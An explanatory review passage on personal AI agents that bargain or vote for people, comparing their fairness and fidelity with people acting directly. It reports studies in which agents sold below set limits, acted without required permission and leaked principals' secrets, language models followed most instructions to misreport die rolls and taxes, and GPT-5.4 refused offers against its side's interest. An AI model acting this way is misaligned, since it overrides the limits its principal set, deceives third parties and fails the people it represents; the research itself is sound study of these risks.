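# Personal AI agents that negotiate or vote for people, compared with people doing it themselves: fairness and fidelity to preferences

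## How an agent's work for a person is judged

A personal AI agent is software that haggles over prices, trades goods, casts votes or speaks in discussions on behalf of a particular person. Most such agents today are large language models, which are programs trained on text to read and write ordinary prose, with added instructions about the person they act for. That person is called the user or the principal, a term from the law governing human agents such as estate agents and attorneys. The counterparty is the person or software on the other side of a deal.

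*The Coasean Singularity?* (Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues, 2025), an economists' survey of how agents may affect markets, gives two reasons people hand over such decisions. The agent may choose better than they would, or it may choose about as well, perhaps slightly worse, with much less effort on their part. Either way, they want agents that are "capable, knowledgeable, and faithful". Experiments on such agents mostly test whether the results are fair to everyone involved and whether the agent did what the person it acted for wanted.

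### From instructions to action

A language model becomes someone's agent through a prompt, a standing set of instructions that it reads before it acts. The person answers an interviewer's questions or writes down what they want, and a developer turns this into the prompt. The model itself doesn't change, so the same model can represent someone else with a different prompt. In *Project Deal* (2026), a week-long office market run by the AI developer Anthropic, the company's model Claude conducted the interviews, each in under ten minutes.

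An agent can use a few sentences from a person to infer preferences the person never stated. Shahidi and colleagues describe a worker on Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies, who wrote that they liked games and puzzles and refused anything that ran over 30 minutes, paid under $10 an hour or required an audio recording. A model with only that description could rank tasks it had never seen and reasonably guess that the worker would dislike video recording too. But agents can also guess wrong, and the economists separate two causes. The person may be unable to put all their preferences into words, or the agent may misread the words it has. They expect better models to reduce misreading, but a better model would still lack whatever the person left out.

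Some agents then act without further permission, as those in Anthropic's market did. *Faithful Delegates?* (Liu, 2026) tests negotiating agents that must sometimes ask first. Suppose Ines is selling a desk. She sets an auto-accept threshold of $80, and her agent may close at that price or better without asking. She also sets a reservation value of $60, the price below which she would rather keep the desk. Prices between the two form an ask-first band, so the agent must check with her before accepting $70.

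A closed deal does not prove that the agent respected such limits. Liu scripted both the principal and the counterparty, and 17 openly available models acting as the agent reached a total of 13,755 agreements. In 48% of these, the agent had sold below the limit, taken a step without the permission it needed, or leaked something the principal wanted kept private. The models were small to mid-sized, so the strongest current ones may do much better. Ranking the models by deal rate gave much the same order as ranking them by faithful conduct, but a model's deal rate does not show whether it acted faithfully in any particular agreement.

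### Surplus and fairness

Surplus is what a party gains from a deal over having no deal. If Ines would accept no less than $60 for her desk and Tom would pay no more than $100, a sale at $70 gives her a surplus of $10 and him $30. To compare negotiations over things as different as desks and hospital bills, Liu rescales the principal's surplus as (v − r) / (v* − r), where v is the value of the deal, r is the reservation value and v* is the best value a faithful agent could have reached. If the best price an agent could have reached for Ines was $90, the sale at $70 scores (70 − 60) / (90 − 60), or about 0.33.

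Outcome fairness is how evenly or proportionally people share such gains. At $80, Ines and Tom split the gains equally, with $20 each. A proportional share depends on differences between people, such as how much each contributed or how much each minds a given burden. *Algorithmic Mediation in Group Decisions* (Lee and Baykal, 2017) traces this distinction to Aristotle and finds the proportional idea in many mathematical methods of fair division. Two housemates who each cook on half the days split the cooking equally. If one hates cooking and the other hates dusting, a proportional method gives them different chores that each regards as the same amount of work. Outcomes can also be unfair between groups of users, for example if people with a cheaper agent regularly pay more than people with a better one. This gap can't be seen in any single sale.

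Perceived fairness is how fair the people affected say a decision was, and it can be lower or higher than outcome fairness. Lee and Baykal had 55 people divide rent, chores, snacks or credit for a game through Spliddit, a website whose algorithms come with mathematical guarantees of fairness. About a third judged the results less than fair (30% for their own share, 36% for the group's), partly because the guarantees rest on assumptions that don't hold for everyone. Spliddit's rent algorithm, for example, assumes that every housemate wants to maximize the difference between what a room is worth to them and what they pay for it, but some people would rather be generous. Participants also made errors when turning their preferences into numbers. In Anthropic's market, sellers whose agent ran on the stronger of two models got $2.68 more on average for the same item, but participants rated the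 two models' deals almost equally fair, at 4.05 and 4.06 on a scale where 4 meant fair to both sides.

### Four tests of fidelity

Preference fidelity is how closely an agent's choices match those its principal would make or endorse. It is independent of fairness. In the desk sale, suppose Ines tells her agent to get the highest price it can, and it gets $98. The agent has been faithful, but Ines gains $38 and Tom only $2. If Tom had already offered $95 and the agent settled for $80 to divide the gains evenly, the result would be fair by the equal-split standard, but the agent would have failed to follow Ines's instruction. An experiment therefore cannot judge fidelity from the price alone, or fairness from obedience alone.

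The simplest test of fidelity is pairwise agreement. The agent and its principal rank the same options, and the experimenter calculates the share of pairs that both put in the same order. Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026), a book exchange among the company's employees, used ten books, which make 45 pairs. After a five-minute chat, the agents' rankings matched their principals' on 61% of pairs, compared with the 50% expected by chance. The measure gives credit for a partly right ranking and doesn't require a market, but it counts every pair equally. Reversing two books the principal would never read lowers the score as much as reversing the principal's top two.

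If a person's actual vote or answer is on record, an experimenter can hide it from the agent and check whether the agent's choice matches it. Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, did this with survey questions and 1,052 American adults. A model given only a person's demographic details picked that person's answer 60.4% of the time. Given a two-hour interview and the person's other survey answers, it did so 72.8% of the time. These figures need to be compared with a baseline, because choosing the most common answer for everyone is right 59.3% of the time. When most people agree on a question, an agent can often match a person's answer without any information about that person.

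The same experiment found that accuracy differed between groups of users. The model with demographic details was 7.9 percentage points more accurate for the best-predicted political group than for the worst, and the richer information narrowed the gap to 5.2 points. Agents can therefore be unfair by representing some groups more faithfully than others. The simulations' success in predicting opinions also did not extend to choices about money. In five economic games with real stakes, such as deciding how much of a sum to give to a stranger, they missed people's choices by 0.27 to 0.29 on a scale from 0 to 1, about the same as predicting the average choice for everyone, which missed by 0.28. An agent that can predict a person's opinions may therefore still be unable to predict how they would bargain.

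A vote or a comment matters through its effect on the group's decision, so one way to judge an agent is to have it take the person's place and see whether the group's result changes. Jarrett, Pîslar and colleagues (2025) developed this test in *Language Agents as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making*, using groups of three to five people in Britain. The participants wrote opinions on a political question, an AI mediator drafted a consensus statement, the participants criticised the draft, and the mediator revised it. The researchers then had models write the criticisms for one or all of the participants and compared the revised statements.

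Researchers who replaced participants in a group exchange with language models argue that replacing a person should leave the expected payoff unchanged, meaning how much each participant would approve of the final statement. They consider copying a person's words too strict a standard, because differently worded criticisms may push the group the same way, and also too weak, because small departures that are harmless in any one message can add up over the exchange. Replacing participants lowered approval little or not at all when the models had been trained on other people's criticisms, while untrained models clearly lowered it. However, an agent can misstate its principal's view and still pass this test if the group would have overruled the principal anyway. When another language model compared the final statements, replacing one person made little difference whichever agent did the writing,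 apparently because the mediator disregards criticisms far from the rest.

The approval scores in that experiment came from a model that predicts human agreement, and Jarrett and colleagues concede that human endorsement is the strongest basis for calling anything a representative. Evaluators can get that endorsement directly by asking the principal afterwards. Anthropic had participants in its office market rate their deals and rank the bundles of goods they got in different runs of the market. Such ratings can reflect wishes that nobody wrote into the prompt, but they also reflect luck, price and the novelty of the experience. A person who sees only one result cannot know what a better agent would have obtained.

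### How consistent people are

All four tests treat the person's answer as the right one, but people do not always give the same answer twice. When Park and colleagues repeated the survey questions two weeks later, participants gave the same answers 79.5% of the time. The best-informed prompt fell 27 points short of a perfect score and about 7 points short of the participants' own consistency. It closed two thirds of the gap between always guessing the most common answer and matching that consistency.

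A person's repeat rate, or how often they give the same answer when asked again, is a sensible benchmark for an agent, but a consistent agent can in principle exceed it. If someone picks option A nine times in ten and B otherwise, at random, two of their own answers agree with probability 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82, while an agent that always picks A matches them 90% of the time. The agent cannot reach 100%, and any shortfall combines its errors with the person's own inconsistency.

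Some of the inconsistency is error. In a laboratory experiment reported in *Menu Design Meets Market Design*, Caspari, Hild and colleagues (2026) had participants choose between bundles of work tasks. Participants only had to pick their favourite and had nothing to gain from misstating it. They made fifteen choices that counted and then, without warning, were allowed to reconsider each one against a bundle they had turned down. They reversed roughly one choice in six, and almost one in five choices involved a bundle that was objectively worse than another on offer. Breaking the menu into a series of two-way choices did not help.

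Fidelity is harder to define when what a person would choose differs from what they would endorse on reflection. If an agent is scored on how well it matches the person's recorded choices, it scores higher for repeating a mistaken first choice than for picking the option the person would later switch to. Evaluators can detect this difference only by asking the person to rate the choice afterwards or answer a second round of questions.

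### Who is compared with whom

Finding out whether agents do as well as people acting for themselves requires comparing the two, but many experiments test only one. The baseline is how people fare when they deal with each other directly. Lee and Baykal provided such a baseline in a second experiment, where groups divided real kitchen chores either through Spliddit or by discussion. Participants saw the divisions they had discussed as fairer, though how much fairer depended on their power within the group and their knowledge of programming. Interviews suggested that people who had taken part in the discussion felt responsible for its result.

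Negotiations between agents are easy to repeat, so they suit questions about the agents themselves. Anthropic ran its market four times with the same people and goods and changed only which models did the trading, which makes the effect of the model fairly easy to isolate. The experiment cannot show whether the agents made trade fairer or less fair, because it had no market in which the employees haggled for themselves.

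Experiments in which people bargain against agents show who gains when only one side automates. The gap between the two sides' results can come from the agent's skill or from people bargaining differently because they know they face software. To measure skill alone, experimenters have to hide whether the opponent is a person or an agent.

When an AI only assists, people keep the final decision. In *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation*, Parisi, Thain and colleagues (2026) had 225 groups of three divide donations between charities, with an AI facilitator in the chat for some rounds but not others. The facilitators did not significantly improve agreement, but they shifted the share going to some charities by up to 5.5 percentage points, even though participants made every allocation themselves. Participants preferred the facilitated rounds, mostly because these felt more inclusive,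 but the transcripts showed that participation was as unequal as in the rounds without a facilitator. The experiment had no human facilitator, so it does not show whether one would have shifted the allocations as much.

What participants trade or vote on matters as much as who does it. Many experiments use induced preferences, meaning that the experimenter assigns each participant's values and so knows the right answer. In a chip-trading game, for instance, players are told privately what each kind of chip is worth to them, so the experimenter can calculate every surplus and exactly how evenly the players shared the gains. This leaves little fidelity to test, because the agent receives its principal's preferences as a list of numbers and only has to maximise a sum. Liu's test is close to this design, with assigned limits and simulated principals, but it can still check whether the agent obeys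 those limits and keeps them secret.

Using real goods makes fidelity worth testing, because a person selling a snowboard, for example, has preferences that an agent can get wrong. But the experimenter no longer knows the seller's true lowest price. The figure a seller gives in an interview may be what they hope to get, or an opening bid, and any surplus calculated from it is only as accurate as that figure.

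## Whether acting through software changes how fairly people treat each other

Delegation can change how people behave even when the agent only follows instructions. Someone instructing an agent may ask for things they wouldn't ask for in person, and someone facing an agent may treat it worse than they would treat the person it represents. Research on human intermediaries gave reason to expect both effects. De Melo, Marsella and Gratch (2018) point out in *Social decisions and fairness change when people's interests are represented* that drug companies prefer to act through an intermediary when they raise a price steeply, and that customers are less angry than if the company had raised it directly.

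### Instructions given in advance

De Melo and colleagues ran four experiments on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Three used the ultimatum game, in which one player, the proposer, receives a sum and offers part of it to a responder. If the responder accepts, both keep their shares; otherwise, both get nothing. People usually offer 40 to 50% and refuse offers of around 20%, although a responder who cared only about money would accept any offer above zero. Participants also played the impunity game, in which a responder who refuses gets nothing but the proposer still keeps their share. A generous offer in that game is therefore better evidence that the proposer cares about fairness.

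In the first experiment, 197 proposers each divided 20 tickets for a $30 lottery in each of two games. Some made their offers directly, while others entered them beforehand into an agent that could only pass them on. Those who programmed an agent offered an average of 7.22 tickets across the two games, compared with 6.39 for those who acted directly. The difference is small and only just statistically significant, and both averages were well below an even split of 10.

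The effect was larger among responders. In the second experiment, 198 people faced an offer of 2 or 3 tickets out of 20. Those with an agent had to decide in advance which offers it should accept. Their agents accepted 39% of the low offers, while people answering directly accepted 62%. Behavioural economists usually count refusing a lopsided offer as fair, because people who refuse give up their own gain to uphold the norm of an even split. But people whose agents refused got no tickets from that game.

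A third experiment, with 300 people, tested whether the software contributed to this effect. Some participants filled in the same table of answers but knew they would play for themselves, without an agent. They accepted 46% of low offers, compared with 45% for people programming agents and 60% for people who answered on the spot. Deciding in advance therefore produced the whole effect. De Melo and colleagues suggest that people who must answer every possible case at once want to be consistent, so they rely on social norms. Someone looking at a single offer of two tickets is more tempted to take it.

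The fourth experiment used a more realistic negotiation, and its result is harder to interpret as fairness. The 96 participants sold mobile phones to a scripted buyer, bargaining over price, warranty and financing. The buyer's first offer was worth 30 points out of a possible 760, and the offers improved by no more than 30 points a round. Sellers who acted through agents reached a deal 23% of the time, compared with 44% for those who negotiated directly. Direct negotiators lowered their demands by an average of 266 points between the first and last rounds, and agents by 80. De Melo and colleagues interpret this as greater resistance to an unfair buyer, but greedier sellers would have behaved the same way. Sellers who used agents may also have expected a more generous buyer, because they had taught their agents by responding to example offers, some worth as much as 470 points.

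The same three researchers found a similar effect on cooperation in *Human Cooperation When Acting Through Autonomous Machines* (2019). Participants faced a dilemma in which a driver's own interest conflicted with the interest of all. They programmed self-driving cars to cooperate more than people did when driving themselves. The study had 1,225 participants, according to the USC Institute for Creative Technologies' *Programming Autonomous Machines Ahead of Time Promotes Selfless Decision Making* (2019). The researchers had expected the opposite result, and they conclude that programming makes the immediate reward for selfishness stand out less. The effect persisted when participants could reprogram their cars during the game, and it also appeared in an abstract version without cars, according to the science magazine Cosmos' *User-programmed autonomous vehicles favour cooperation over competition*.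 *The Influence of Automation and Culture on Human Cooperation* describes a later experiment in which people also cooperated more through programmed vehicles than in direct interaction.

Delegating to agents may also help groups reach a shared goal. In *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma*, Fernández Domingos, Terrucha and colleagues (2022) gave groups of six people ten rounds to pay a total of 120 units into a shared account. Each member started with 40 units and could pay in 0, 2 or 4 per round. If the group fell short, its members faced a 90% risk of losing everything they had kept. The target was reached by eight of the 12 groups that played directly, 13 of the 15 whose members each picked a ready-made agent, and seven of the eight whose members each customised one. With so few groups, two more successes among those playing directly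 would have removed most of the gap. Payoffs also varied more when people delegated, so the higher success rate did not mean that members shared the burden more evenly.

Fernández Domingos and colleagues think an agent works as a commitment device. Once the game begins, the person it acts for can no longer give in to temptation or stop paying because someone else has stopped. This explanation fits their own game better than the driving experiments, where people cooperated more even though they could change their instructions along the way.

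### Honesty and the form of the instruction

Participants in those games could be selfish without lying. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) tested what happens when people can earn more by lying, in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*. They showed 597 Americans ten rolls of a die and paid them one cent for each point they reported, whatever the die had shown. Honest reports of the ten rolls earned 35 cents in total, and reporting ten sixes earned 60. One group reported the rolls themselves, and the other three each instructed a simple agent in a different way.

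| How participants reported | What counted as honest | Honest participants |
|---|---|---|
| In person | Reporting every roll as shown | 95% |
| Writing a rule for each number on the die | Six truthful rules | About 75% |
| Choosing data to train the agent | The dataset with truthful reports | About 50% |
| Setting a dial between accuracy and profit | The "maximize accuracy" setting | About 15% |

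In a second experiment, 801 people could choose whether to delegate. About half did, and their honesty rates were almost the same as in the first experiment. The researchers explain the pattern by how morally uncomfortable it is to lie. Someone who writes "if the roll is 1, report 6" has to state the lie, while someone who turns a dial towards profit leaves the agent to work out which rolls to misreport.

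The percentages exaggerate the differences somewhat. Only one of the dial's seven settings counted as honest, so people choosing at random would have been honest 14% of the time, compared with 33% for people choosing at random among the three datasets. Köbis and colleagues therefore also compared the numbers reported, rather than sorting people into honest and dishonest, and tried different labels for the dial. Their main findings held both times, so the ordering looks sound even if the gap between 95% and 15% depends partly on the options people were given.

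People normally instruct today's agents in ordinary prose. When 390 participants wrote such instructions for the die task, they classified about a quarter of the instructions as asking for some cheating, a share similar to that with explicit rules. Independent readers classified 40% that way. Participants asked for no more cheating from a language model than from a human agent, but the models were much more likely than people to comply. Köbis and colleagues recruited 975 people to carry out the instructions and paid them more if they complied, yet many still refused to cheat.

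The difference also appeared in a tax task, in which people reported earnings that were taxed at 35%, with the tax going to the Red Cross. Across the two tasks, human agents followed only about 25 to 40% of the instructions to cheat as much as possible, while the models followed about 95% in the die task and 60% in the tax task. The models were GPT-4, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3, all from 2023 or 2024, so current models may refuse more often. In the die task, general reminders about honesty usually stopped GPT-4 from cheating, but not the other models. In the tax task, a reminder at the end of the principal's message made every model except Llama mostly honest. An explicit ban on misreporting, added in the same place, worked best in both tasks. A principal who wants to cheat has no reason to add one, so the agent's developer would have to, and would need a separate ban for each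 kind of task.

These models nearly always reported honestly when asked to. *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?* (Hoshino, Kitadai and Nishino, 2026) found that language models also state preferences truthfully more often than human subjects do in comparable matching markets. The cheating in the die and tax tasks began with the principal, so it is a different problem from agents misleading a counterparty without being asked.

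### Whether the form of instruction explains the conflict

The form of instruction could explain why the two sets of results differ. Most participants in the bargaining experiments had to specify every offer or answer, while the least honest participants in the die task only set a goal. Perhaps people behave better when they have to spell out what the agent will do than when they can be vague.

This explains why the three kinds of agent differed in the die task, but not why people who wrote explicit rules were less honest than people who reported in person. Köbis and colleagues had not expected that drop from 95% to 75%. The contrast with the bargaining experiments may come partly from the different starting points. Delegation could hardly raise an honesty rate of 95%, while offers of about 6 tickets out of 20 had plenty of room to become fairer.

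People are also more willing to authorise deceptive tactics for an agent than for themselves when the tactics are named outright. Mell, Lucas and colleagues tested this in *The Effects of Experience on Deception in Human-Agent Negotiation* (2020), which was meant to challenge the earlier findings on fairness, although Gratch worked on both projects. They asked 741 people to imagine negotiating over something important, such as a house or a car, and to rate 17 tactics from 1 (never authorise) to 7 (certainly authorise). In one tactic, the agent "intentionally misrepresents" the principal's goals. The deceptive tactics averaged 4.17 among people who imagined programming an agent and 3.86 among those who imagined negotiating in person. A follow-up with 173 people found a similar gap, but the sample was too small for it to be statistically significant.

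The deception score combines misrepresentation with shows of anger or disappointment and with withholding information, such as one's bottom line. Participants were much more willing to authorise withholding information (5.09) than misrepresentation (3.69). Hiding the lowest price a seller would take is ordinary bargaining, and revealing it counts as a failure in Liu's test of negotiating agents. A higher deception score is therefore weaker evidence of dishonesty than a false report of a die roll. The score also measures intentions, because nobody in these two experiments negotiated.

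Among people who imagined negotiating in person, experienced negotiators approved of deception more than novices did. Novices approved of it almost as much as experienced negotiators among those who imagined programming an agent, and the difference was not significant. The prospect of having an agent do the deceiving seems to have removed some of the novices' reluctance.

A single negotiation could also change people's instructions. In a third experiment, 190 people chose tactics for an agent that would bargain for lottery tickets. They then spent ten minutes negotiating against what they believed was another participant's agent, and chose again. Average approval of deception rose from 4.10 to 4.32 among people who had faced a tough agent, and fell from 4.30 to 3.99 among those who had faced a fair one. Only the fall was significant on its own, but the difference between the two groups' changes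 was also significant. The tough agents had not lied, and whether an agent was polite or rude made no reliable difference. In one of the self-driving car experiments, people also adjusted their programs to the way others had treated them.

How fairly people act through agents probably depends as much on what they can gain by being selfish as on how they give their instructions. A low offer in the ultimatum game may be refused, and a group that contributes too little to the shared account is likely to lose everything. False die reports simply paid more, and nobody could retaliate. People's choices of ready-made agents support this explanation, because they differed between two games with much the same form of delegation. In the game with the shared account, people chose generous and reciprocating agents more often than the researchers' model had predicted. But when Köbis and colleagues let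 people choose agents by their record of past die reports, they preferred dishonest ones.

Incentives can't fully explain the fairer offers either, because De Melo and colleagues report the same pattern in the impunity game, where proposers had nothing to fear from a refusal. But Fernández Domingos and colleagues, reviewing earlier work, note that people designing agents for trading and negotiation made them more selfish than people bargaining directly, so explicit rules don't guarantee fairness.

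None of these experiments compared bargainers who wrote rules with bargainers who only set a goal, which would be the direct test. For now, the die task gives the best reason for caution about common prompts like "Get me the best price you can", which is closer to a goal than a rule because it leaves the agent to decide whether to bluff. Written negotiating playbooks are closer to rules, since they require people to state what they want the agent to do.

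### How people treat someone else's agent

The proposers who divided lottery tickets also offered less when they believed that the responder was an agent acting for another participant. The half who believed this offered 6.34 tickets on average, while the half who believed that the responder was the participant offered 7.27. In both cases, a person would supposedly receive the tickets.

A much larger experiment found the same reaction to a language model. In *Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions*, Dvorak, Stumpf and colleagues (2025) had 2,905 people play five games in which ChatGPT could make decisions for one of the two players, who still received the money. When the use of ChatGPT was disclosed, the other player chose separately how to act toward the human and toward ChatGPT. In a game where one player can entrust money to the other in the hope of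 a return, 74% trusted a human and 62% trusted ChatGPT. In the prisoner's dilemma, where each player does better by not cooperating but both do better if both cooperate, cooperation was 56% with a human and 49% with ChatGPT. Offers in the ultimatum game were about 6% lower when made to ChatGPT.

*Generative AI Triggers Welfare-Reducing Decisions in Humans* (Dvorak, Stumpf and colleagues, 2024), an earlier version of the paper, reports an overall loss in expected payoffs of 6%, ranging from 3% in the prisoner's dilemma to 10% in the ultimatum game. Participants made the two decisions side by side, which may have drawn their attention to the difference between a human and a model and so enlarged the gap.

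Personalising the model did not lead people to treat it better. Some of the people ChatGPT acted for first answered seven either-or questions about themselves, such as whether they preferred fairness or efficiency, and ChatGPT then decided as a person with those answers would. Their counterparts knew this, but on average they did not think that the model represented the other person adequately. Seven answers give little information about a person, so a better-informed agent might be more convincing.

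The bad treatment disappeared when people couldn't tell whether they faced a human or ChatGPT. They behaved much as they did towards a human, even though they expected others to delegate to ChatGPT. People who could delegate did so slightly more often when the other side couldn't see it, 41% of the time compared with 38%.

Single decisions like these leave out the back and forth of bargaining. Fu, Hanaki and Wang (2026), in *Do Humans Bargain Differently with AI?*, therefore had 78 people in Osaka divide 100 points through alternating offers. The first player proposes a split. The second can accept it or make a counteroffer, and the first can then accept that or make a final proposal. With each new stage, the points lose 40% of their remaining value for the first player and 60% for the second.

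If both players care only about money, the first player should open by offering 16 of the 100 points and keep 84. At the third stage, the first player could take all 100 points, worth 100 × 0.6² = 36. To match that at the second stage, the other player would have to offer 60 points, since 60 × 0.6 = 36, and would keep 40, worth 40 × 0.4 = 16. An opening offer of 16 is therefore enough. Almost nobody made that offer; people opened by offering other people an average of 41.7 points, and offered an agent running on OpenAI's GPT-5.4 an average of 38.2. Even splits made up 27 of the 130 opening offers to humans and 9 of the 130 to the agent.

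In another condition, the agent's points could go to a person. Each participant had a 50% chance of being paid for their own result, and otherwise received what an agent in the same role had earned against somebody else. This hardly changed opening offers, which averaged 38.3 points, but it made people more willing to accept the agent's offers. People refused 14.7% of opening offers below 50 points from humans, 14.0% from agents whose points went to nobody, and 2.4% from agents whose points might go to a participant. The agent offered 40 points almost every time in both agent conditions, so differences in its offers can't explain the fall in refusals.

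Fu and colleagues interpret the fall as concern for the human who would lose money. They suggest that first movers thought more about how much they could get away with, because they held the stronger position, while responders had to choose directly whether to deprive someone of a payoff. But the instructions described the rule only as something that affected participants' own pay, without stating outright that the agent's points could go to someone else. Most participants understood the rule, and many said it had not strongly affected their decisions. The rule also made participants' own results matter less to their earnings, so the experiment can't isolate concern for the person who would lose money. Each condition had only 26 participants, who made the same kinds of decision over ten rounds.

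Other evidence makes it plausible that people care about whoever benefits from a machine's earnings. In an experiment with 1,198 people, von Schenk, Klockmann and Köbis (2023), in *Social Preferences Toward Humans and Machines*, found that participants were much more generous and reciprocal towards a machine when they knew a human received its earnings than when they knew no human did. When participants could simply give money away, they were willing to share nearly twice as much if told a human would receive it as when given no information, according to the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Social Preferences Towards Machines and Humans*.

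### What this means for someone who sends an agent

Someone who openly sends an agent should expect slightly worse offers. Offers to an agent acting for a person were lower than offers to humans by about 13% in the lottery-ticket experiment, 8% in the Osaka experiment and 6% in the experiment with ChatGPT. If Tom would have offered Ines $20 of the $40 they could gain from the sale of her desk, he might offer her agent $1 to $3 less. A skilled negotiator could easily make up that loss, but these experiments were not designed to measure skill.

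People respond to an agent's offers much as they do to a person's. In de Melo and colleagues' second experiment and the Osaka experiment, they accepted unfair offers from humans and agents at almost equal rates, and in the ChatGPT experiment they demanded only slightly more from the model than from a human. The disadvantage of using an agent is thus mainly that other people offer it less, so it may help to have the agent make the first offer.

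Bargaining with an agent also failed less often. In Osaka, pairs of humans failed to agree in 11 of 130 games, while pairs of a human and an agent failed in 5 of 260, or in none of 260 when a participant might receive the agent's earnings. Participants reported less anger and disappointment towards the agent than towards a human opponent.

But GPT-5.4 did not always serve the interests of the side it played for. Its prompt gave it the rules, its role and the history of the game. It refused 41 of people's opening offers, and in 40 of those cases its counteroffer would have left it with less than the offer it had refused. It typically offered the other player almost 60 points and kept about 40, which were worth only 16 or 17 after the delay. People sometimes refuse offers at their own expense too, but they may not want an agent to do so for them. Someone who cares only about the money would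 have to say so in the agent's instructions.

Hiding the agent would avoid the penalty if the other side couldn't tell, but it would withhold information that would have changed their decision. Telling them that a real person will receive the money is more open and may reduce the penalty, though the players facing ChatGPT already knew this and still offered less. How the agent behaves may matter more. *Cooperation with autonomous machines through culture and emotion* (de Melo and Terada, 2019) reports experiments in Japan and the United States in which people cooperated as much with machines as with humans if the machines displayed cooperative emotions, such as joy after both sides had cooperated.

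People who use an agent can also end up with less because they instruct it to offer more than they would offer themselves. In the lottery-ticket experiment, people who programmed an agent offered about 0.8 tickets more than people who acted directly, and agents received about 0.9 tickets less than humans did. A person who used an agent while everyone else acted in person would therefore offer more and receive less. If both sides used agents and the two effects simply added up, they would almost cancel out, and offers would be about as fair as those between two people dealing directly.

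## Trading games played by people, by language models and by people with AI help

In most of the games described so far, two players divided a fixed sum, so one could gain only what the other gave up. But when people trade things they value differently, both can gain, and a skilled negotiator may find deals that others would miss. In *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining*, Qian, Zhu and colleagues (2025) designed a trading game to measure this skill. They had groups of people play it, then replayed the same games with language models and with a program written for the task.

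### How the chip game works

Three players each start with ten chips of every colour in the game. The simplest version has green and red chips, the next adds blue, and the hardest also adds purple. A green chip is worth $0.50 to everyone, so it works much like money. For every other colour, the computer randomly assigns each player a value between $0.10 and $1.00 a chip. Players know their own values but nobody else's.

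The game lasts nine turns, three for each player. On each turn, one player proposes to swap chips of one colour for chips of another. The other two decide privately, at the same time, whether to accept. If both accept, the computer picks one of them at random to make the trade. If neither does, the turn passes. Everyone can see each player's chips and all completed trades. Human players receive their gains in real money.

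Suppose a green chip is worth $0.50 to both players, while a blue chip is worth $0.20 to Player A and $0.90 to Player B. If A swaps four blue chips for four of B's green ones, A gives up $0.80 and receives $2.00, a gain of $1.20. B gives up $2.00 and receives $3.60, a gain of $1.60. If A gets five green chips for the four blue, A's gain rises to $1.70 and B's falls to $1.10. The total stays at $2.80 because both players value green chips equally. To raise the total, A has to trade more blue chips to B. If A swapped all ten for B's ten green chips, they would gain $7.00 between them.

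Qian and colleagues compare each group's total gain with the Pareto bound, the most the group could have gained without leaving anyone worse off than at the start. They calculate this bound by linear programming, a standard method for maximising a sum within fixed limits. Using the value each player puts on a chip of each colour, they look for the allocation that gives the players' final chips the highest total value to their holders. The number of chips of each colour must stay the same, nobody can hold fewer than zero of any colour, and each player's final chips must be worth at least as much to them as their first ones.

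Because of the last limit, the best allocation doesn't always give each chip to whoever values it most. Suppose blue and green are the only colours, and B values blue chips at $0.90 each while the other two players value them at $0.80. Moving all their blue chips to B would create the most value, but they would need $16 in return for the 20 chips, and B has only $5 worth of green chips to offer.

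Real groups should fall short of the bound, which Qian and colleagues calculate using everyone's private values. They cite a theorem by the economists Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite that when people bargain with private values, no procedure can guarantee both that they find every worthwhile trade and that nobody gains by misrepresenting what things are worth to them.

### Similar totals from different bargaining

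The human players were 216 Americans recruited through Prolific. They played 144 games in groups of three, with two games per group. Qian and colleagues then gave the same chips and values to groups of three identical agents. Some groups ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o and others on Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, both from 2024, with prompts adapted from the instructions for people.

The specially written program, called a Bayesian agent, multiplies its own gain from each possible trade by the chance that at least one other player would profit from accepting, then proposes the trade with the highest result. After every answer, it rules out chip values that don't fit that answer. For instance, if both other players refuse to pay five green chips for four blue, it rules out that either of them values a blue chip at more than $0.625.

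Player A's choice between asking for four and five green chips shows why such a program bargains hard. At the start of the game, the others' values for blue could be anything from $0.10 to $1.00. The chance that at least one of them would profit from giving four green chips is about 80%, so A can expect to gain 0.80 × $1.20, or $0.96. For five green chips, the chance falls to about 66%, but A's expected gain rises to 0.66 × $1.70, or $1.12, so asking for five is better on average.

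To judge how fair the proposals were, Qian and colleagues divided the number of chips offered by the number requested. A ratio of 1 is an even swap, while a higher one means that the proposer offered more chips than they asked for. They also calculated the proposer's own gain. In the three-colour game, the accepted proposals looked like this:

| Players | Share of the Pareto bound reached | Chips offered per chip requested | Proposer's average gain |
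|---|---|---|---|
| People | 59% | 1.04 | $1.21 |
| GPT-4o | 62% | 1.77 | $0.44 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 42% | 1.39 | $0.33 |
| Bayesian agents | 80% | 0.94 | $3.17 |

Across the three versions of the game, people reached 54–60% of the bound, GPT-4o 54–69%, Gemini 37–42% and the Bayesian agents 73–80%. GPT-4o and people did not differ significantly in any version. The Bayesian agents clearly beat people when there were three or four colours, but with two colours the gap could have been due to chance. Having the language models draft several proposals and choose among them made little difference.

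People and GPT-4o reached similar totals in different ways. People mostly offered about as many chips as they asked for. GPT-4o often offered more, sometimes as many as five for one, and its copies seldom refused one another's offers. It gained so little from its own proposals that most of the surplus probably went to whichever copy accepted. This hardly matters in a group of identical agents, because each copy gets back when accepting what it concedes when proposing. An agent that made the same offers to tougher bargainers would give away its principal's chips and get little in return. Qian and colleagues never mixed people and agents in one group, so their experiment does not show how much a person would lose this way.

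The language models also failed a simple test of fidelity. Their prompt told them to make as much money as possible and never to propose a trade that would lose money, but many of their proposals would have lost money. In the two-colour game, Gemini's accepted proposals cost it an average of about 30 cents each. Qian and colleagues suggest that the models made such offers because they learned from cooperative conversations or because they concede to secure agreement.

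The researchers also checked which decisions players would have been better off changing. Sometimes a player accepted a decent trade and then lacked the chips for a better one on the next turn. This was slightly more common among the language models, which fits the view that they looked only one step ahead. People and language models both made more regrettable proposals than the Bayesian agents, which mostly lost out by refusing trades.

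The Bayesian agents might do worse against people. They are built on the assumption that a player will accept any profitable trade, which always held in these games because their opponents were copies of them. People often refuse lopsided offers even when they would gain from them, as in the ultimatum game.

### Whether an even swap is a fair one

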